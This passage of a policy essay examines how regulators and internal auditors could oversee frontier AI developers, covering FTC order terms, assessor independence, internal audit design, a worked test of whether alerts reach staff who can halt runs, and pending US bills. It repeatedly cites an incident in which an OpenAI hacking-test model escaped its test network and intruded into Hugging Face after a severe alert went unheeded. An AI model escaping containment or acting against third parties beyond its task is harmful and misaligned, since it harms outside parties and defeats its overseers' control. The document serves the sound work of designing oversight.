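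Auditors under the old system reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. It also dealt with smoke, which a second team can measure again, whereas an assessor's judgement of whether a company would respond well to an escaped model is harder to check.

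US practice falls between these systems. Under Galeotti's memo, a company nominates three to five candidates for monitor and says which it prefers, and prosecutors interview them and can ask for others. This keeps out candidates with obvious conflicts of interest, but a monitor who wants future work still has a reason to please companies. Letting officials choose risks favouritism and a poor grasp of the technology. Choosing at random from a published list of qualified assessors would reduce the scope for favouritism on both sides.

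### Terms for an order against an AI developer

California's lawsuit or the FTC's investigation of AI developers could end in a settlement of this kind. To avoid Boeing's problem, the order would have to cover the danger, whichever law the case began under. A developer that settled a claim of exaggerating its safeguards by promising only to be honest in future could accurately describe a test machine as online and leave it online. Courts expect an FTC order to be reasonably related to the violation, so for the order to cover weak containment, the agency's lawyers would need to challenge it as an unfair practice from the start.

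The order would also need to name particular controls. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security programme. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce because it did not tell the company what to do. A court could much more easily enforce a duty to check, before each hacking test, that the machine used can reach only approved addresses, even if the machine belongs to a contractor. To keep such duties from becoming obsolete, the order could let the developer replace a control once the assessor confirmed that the new one did at least as well in the same tests.

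The regulator should choose the assessor and pay it from a fund that the developer finances. The assessor should not accept anything else of value from the developer, including free use of its models, which METR accepted when it investigated OpenAI's agents. It should be able to read any log, question any employee, and examine both how a system was designed and whether staff followed the rules. PwC's reports on Facebook show the risk of mainly checking that a company's chosen controls are running.

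The developer should have to tell the assessor promptly about every escape, however harmless it seems. Under the 2019 order, Facebook has 30 days to report an incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. A 30-day limit would be too slow for an AI developer, because the main intrusion into Hugging Face began only two weeks after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. A limit of two or three days would be safer.

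Finally, the order should last until the controls have worked for a set period, such as a year, and it should specify in advance what happens if they fail. For example, a developer that failed a test of its containment would have to suspend hacking tests until it passed. Meta had never agreed to a comparable restriction on new products, so the FTC had to propose one four years later and defend it in court. A developer would resist such a term, and the regulator might have to offer something in return. If the maximum penalty was only a few hundred thousand dollars, as it could be in California's case, the regulator could sensibly waive all of it.

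## Proposals for auditors and government evaluators inside AI developers

Several proposals would send auditors or government evaluators into AI developers before anything has gone wrong, whereas Facebook's assessor and Boeing's compliance consultant arrived only after the government had accused each company of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, three bills in Congress and one in California would require some form of outside examination. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House had also told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

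### Regulating the company, and which companies

Lawmakers can attach duties to an AI model or to the company that builds it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for attaching them to the company, and compares drugs with banking to explain why. A drugmaker can rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. At a bank, one failed process can quickly make a safe product risky, so regulators oversee the whole firm. AI developers seem closer to banks, since they keep changing their models and how they run them.

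A rule about models would also miss some dangers, such as a thief stealing a training method, an employee sabotaging a safety system, or managers quietly abolishing an internal check. Many small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is too small for the law to cover. OpenAI's July accident fits this argument because it depended on a shared service, missing monitors and a decision to let a test continue, as well as on the model's capabilities.

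The hardest problem is deciding which companies to cover. Most laws start from the computing power used in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Computing power is also hard to count, since lawmakers must decide whether to include failed runs and the computing used to generate training data. A rule that covered only models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

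Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. A laboratory that spent $2 billion and had no revenue would meet that test, but would not be subject to the main duties of California's SB 53, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. A federal draft from June 2026 would have covered developers with revenue above $50 million (FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*) and put heavier duties on those above $500 million (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

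A developer could try to stay under a spending limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious if one of the five to ten US companies at the frontier tried it.

They have fewer solutions for cheap competitors. If the cost of a given level of ability halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $250 million in two years, and a company could build it without coming near the threshold. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to dangerous systems behind the frontier, and mainly recommend strengthening the infrastructure that such systems might attack. Evaluators inside the largest companies would therefore do little to reduce this risk.

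### The case for internal audit

A regulator with a right of entry would still depend on people inside the company who know how its controls work. Under the three lines model, an AI developer's research and product teams would be the first line, its safety, security and compliance specialists the second, and its internal auditors, who check both, the third. A safety team that runs the tests for dangerous abilities cannot also act as internal auditor, because it would be judging its own work.

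In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors more accurate information than managers do, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Either of the last two might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board before the July intrusion.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and another that found audits of computer systems can improve information security. Much of this research is correlational, however, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

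Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious because AI development has few settled practices, but auditors can still find some failures, such as an unanswered alert, without a theory of AI safety.

### Designing the audit team

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices, starting with what to audit. They compare three levels at which to audit by how quickly the findings go out of date, how much the work costs, and how much it delays releases.

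| Level | Example of a question | Findings go out of date | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do access limits, logs and monitors work in daily use? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Can a warning reach someone with the power to act? | Slowly | Low | Low |

So far, developers have mostly bought outside checks of their models, from organisations such as METR and Irregular. These checks examine the source of the danger directly but offer no protection if someone steals the model. An audit of OpenAI's prototype could have confirmed that it was good at hacking without revealing that the test network had a security flaw or that staff had to justify stopping a run. Audits of systems and governance are cheaper and would have been more relevant.

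However, the rating for governance may be too optimistic. OpenAI changed its rules on severe alerts in August and announced further controls in November. A spring audit of its escalation rules would have been out of date within months.

Gomez and colleagues follow normal audit practice on reporting lines. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's largest risks, the board approves it, and the auditors report to the board. This protects the auditors only if the board is itself independent, which is harder to achieve in a company that its founders dominate. It would be sensible to also let a committee of outside directors decide the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal.

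A developer can staff the team with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and pose less risk of leaks, but outsiders are more credible. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief auditor brings in specialists. The chief auditor could then have employees handle the most sensitive records and outsiders check the rest.

The auditors' access determines what they can conclude. Policies, organisation charts and system documents are enough to judge a control's design, but not its operation, which also takes incident records, interviews, logs and sometimes code. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit the risk of leaks:

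- tiered access, so that only a few auditors see the most sensitive material
- a clean room, where auditors can examine records but cannot take copies away
- limits on how long an auditor has access and how much they can retrieve.

Finally, the company has to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about three releases at once. More frequent audits stay relevant but take more of the safety team's time. The company could set different schedules for different checks, with software checking every test machine's connection continuously, alerts reviewed quarterly, and the board's oversight reviewed annually.

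There is little public sign that any leading developer has internal auditors who do this for safety. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, but a department that checks accounts and office security may never look at a hacking test. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing does not guarantee that it has an internal audit function, because Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require one.

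### Testing whether alerts reach someone who can act

Suppose a developer has adopted OpenAI's 30-minute rule on severe alerts, and an auditor wants to know whether alerts from evaluation runs over a six-month period reached someone with the power to halt those runs.

The auditor begins with a complete list of runs, which should not come from the team that operates the monitor. The software that allocates computing time recorded 2,400 evaluation runs, but the monitor's records cover only 2,340. The 60 missing runs are already a failure, since nobody could have received an alert about them.

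The monitor raised 940 alerts, grading 40 as severe and 900 as minor. The auditor examines all 40 severe alerts and a random sample of 60 minor ones. For each, the auditor collects the time of the alert, the record of who opened it, the duty roster, the list of people whose accounts can stop a run, the run's log, and any written reason for letting the run continue.

A severe alert counts as a failure if any of the following is true:

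- Nobody on duty opened it within 30 minutes.
- The person who opened it could not stop the run without someone else's permission.
- The run continued past 30 minutes without recorded proof that the alert was false.

The result does not depend on whether harm followed. A developer passes if it pauses for a false alarm, and fails if it continues without recording a reason, even if the run turns out to be harmless. The last condition is essential. OpenAI's alert of 27 June reached the responders on duty, who advised that the run could continue, so an auditor who checked only whether the alert was delivered might have recorded a pass.

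In this example, 36 of the 40 severe alerts pass, or 90%, which sounds respectable. But the auditor also finds that three of the 60 sampled minor alerts should have been severe. That is 5%, which suggests about 45 such errors among the 900. If none of those alerts reached anyone who could stop the run, the developer really had about 85 severe alerts and handled

36 ÷ 85 = 42%

of them correctly. The estimate is rough, since three errors in a sample of 60 are compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, or about 110 alerts. Even so, the grading of alerts is probably a bigger problem than the four failures the developer could have found by itself.

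The auditor tells the head of security about the unmonitored runs the same day, in case any are still going. The managers responsible can correct factual mistakes in the draft report but cannot change its conclusions. The chief auditor then presents the report to the board's risk committee without executives present, and the committee sets a deadline for fixes. An evaluator working for a regulator would send the regulator the same report at the same time. The auditor repeats the test on the next quarter's alerts to see whether the fixes worked.

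### The bills in Congress and California

None of the current bills would require exactly this test, but each would give outsiders some role. Under all three federal bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who examines developers or models | What officials could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
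|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Release of a model judged too dangerous | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without approval | Senator Schiff's bill, announced 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | House bill from Representative Trahan |
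| California's AB 1 | Evaluators the state assigns | Training, use or release, by emergency order | Introduced 7 December |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the federal bills. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

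Most of this would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days could release about five in those 18 months.

In September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

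The FRONTIER Act has lost some of its original political support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July with members of both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The think tank FAI says the July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision also sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier might have little to measure a developer against except the developer's own promises.

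California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the newest proposal, introduced by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on 7 December (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Developers would have to assess severe threats before using a model internally as well as before release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

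The bill's supporters include Attorney General Bonta and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, who is a co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it on the assumption that its author will fix some technical problems, and expects something similar to pass. But the legislature has only just begun considering the bill, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with a federal draft that would override state laws on model development for three years.

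A right to approve releases, like a cap on them, would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Tests before internal use might not have prevented it either, since the accident happened during a test. A government evaluator who ran ExploitGym on the same leaky network could have caused the same accident. Evaluators therefore need the power to inspect how a developer conducts its tests and to halt them. AB 1 comes closest to this, because it would let the state suspend training and use.

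The proposals also differ in who picks the evaluator. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, and AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, so developers could not choose a lenient one under either bill. Under the White House's deadline, developers hire their own auditors. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI license the verifiers, which would keep out unqualified firms. But if developers still choose and pay a verifier from the licensed firms, verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

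In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators could finish their work first. Amodei opposes a general pause, however.

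### Objections to evaluators inside companies

California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). One pitfall is that evaluators may come to adopt the company's point of view. An internal auditor depends on the company for a salary, and a government evaluator who spends years in a developer's office may hope to work there later for several times the pay. The usual remedies are to rotate evaluators between companies and bar them from taking a job with a developer for a year or two after inspecting it. These would help, but they would make the posts less attractive to people with other options. Independence alone is also not enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not work for the bank and still hesitated.

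Developers can reasonably worry about exposing their secrets, especially if the same evaluators visit several competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat a poorly guarded training method as a danger in its own right, because a hostile state could use it. But many of the most useful checks need little secret material. An evaluator can use timestamps, rosters and access lists to test whether alerts reached the right person, without seeing a model's weights or the method behind them. A developer that refused to hand over a duty roster on security grounds would deserve suspicion. Transcripts of a model's reasoning are more sensitive, so it makes sense to review them in clean rooms.

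The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. Commenting on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compulsory test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It also suggests that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Ten evaluators at each of five developers would make a team of 50, a modest number for a national government, though their salaries would have to compete with what the developers pay.

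California cannot count on ready-made auditors soon, because its new registry does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The shortage is less severe for system and governance audits because, as Gomez and colleagues note, ordinary computer-security and audit skills transfer well to them. A regulator could start with these audits and add model tests as it hires specialists.

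Critics also argue that audits cannot keep pace with the technology. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, accepts that rules fixed in law will not work and wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead. Competition could well produce faster methods, but it could also make verifiers more lenient unless the government checks their work and assigns them to companies. A better answer to the problem of speed is to audit controls that change slowly and will still matter when today's models are obsolete, such as whether a test machine is offline and whether the person on call can stop a run.

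Compulsory audits could also entrench the largest companies. If evaluation cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it, while Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.03%. A company at the June draft's lower threshold of $50 million would spend 40%, so a legislature should not put the full duty on companies of that size. A high threshold avoids most of this harm, although a growing company might then limit its growth to stay below it, as some small listed companies seem to have done under Sarbanes-Oxley.

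In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a broader charge, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Companies sometimes ask for rules that they can meet and their rivals cannot, and Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

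But Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, which would have to accept evaluators, wait before using its best models for research, and risk having its training blocked. Companies are also not alone in asking for audits. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", according to ARI (2026). The coalition also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the standards. Sacks's warning is therefore fair if developers can write the standard, choose the evaluator and override stricter state laws, but it is much less persuasive against a bill that lets the government choose the evaluator and stop a training run.
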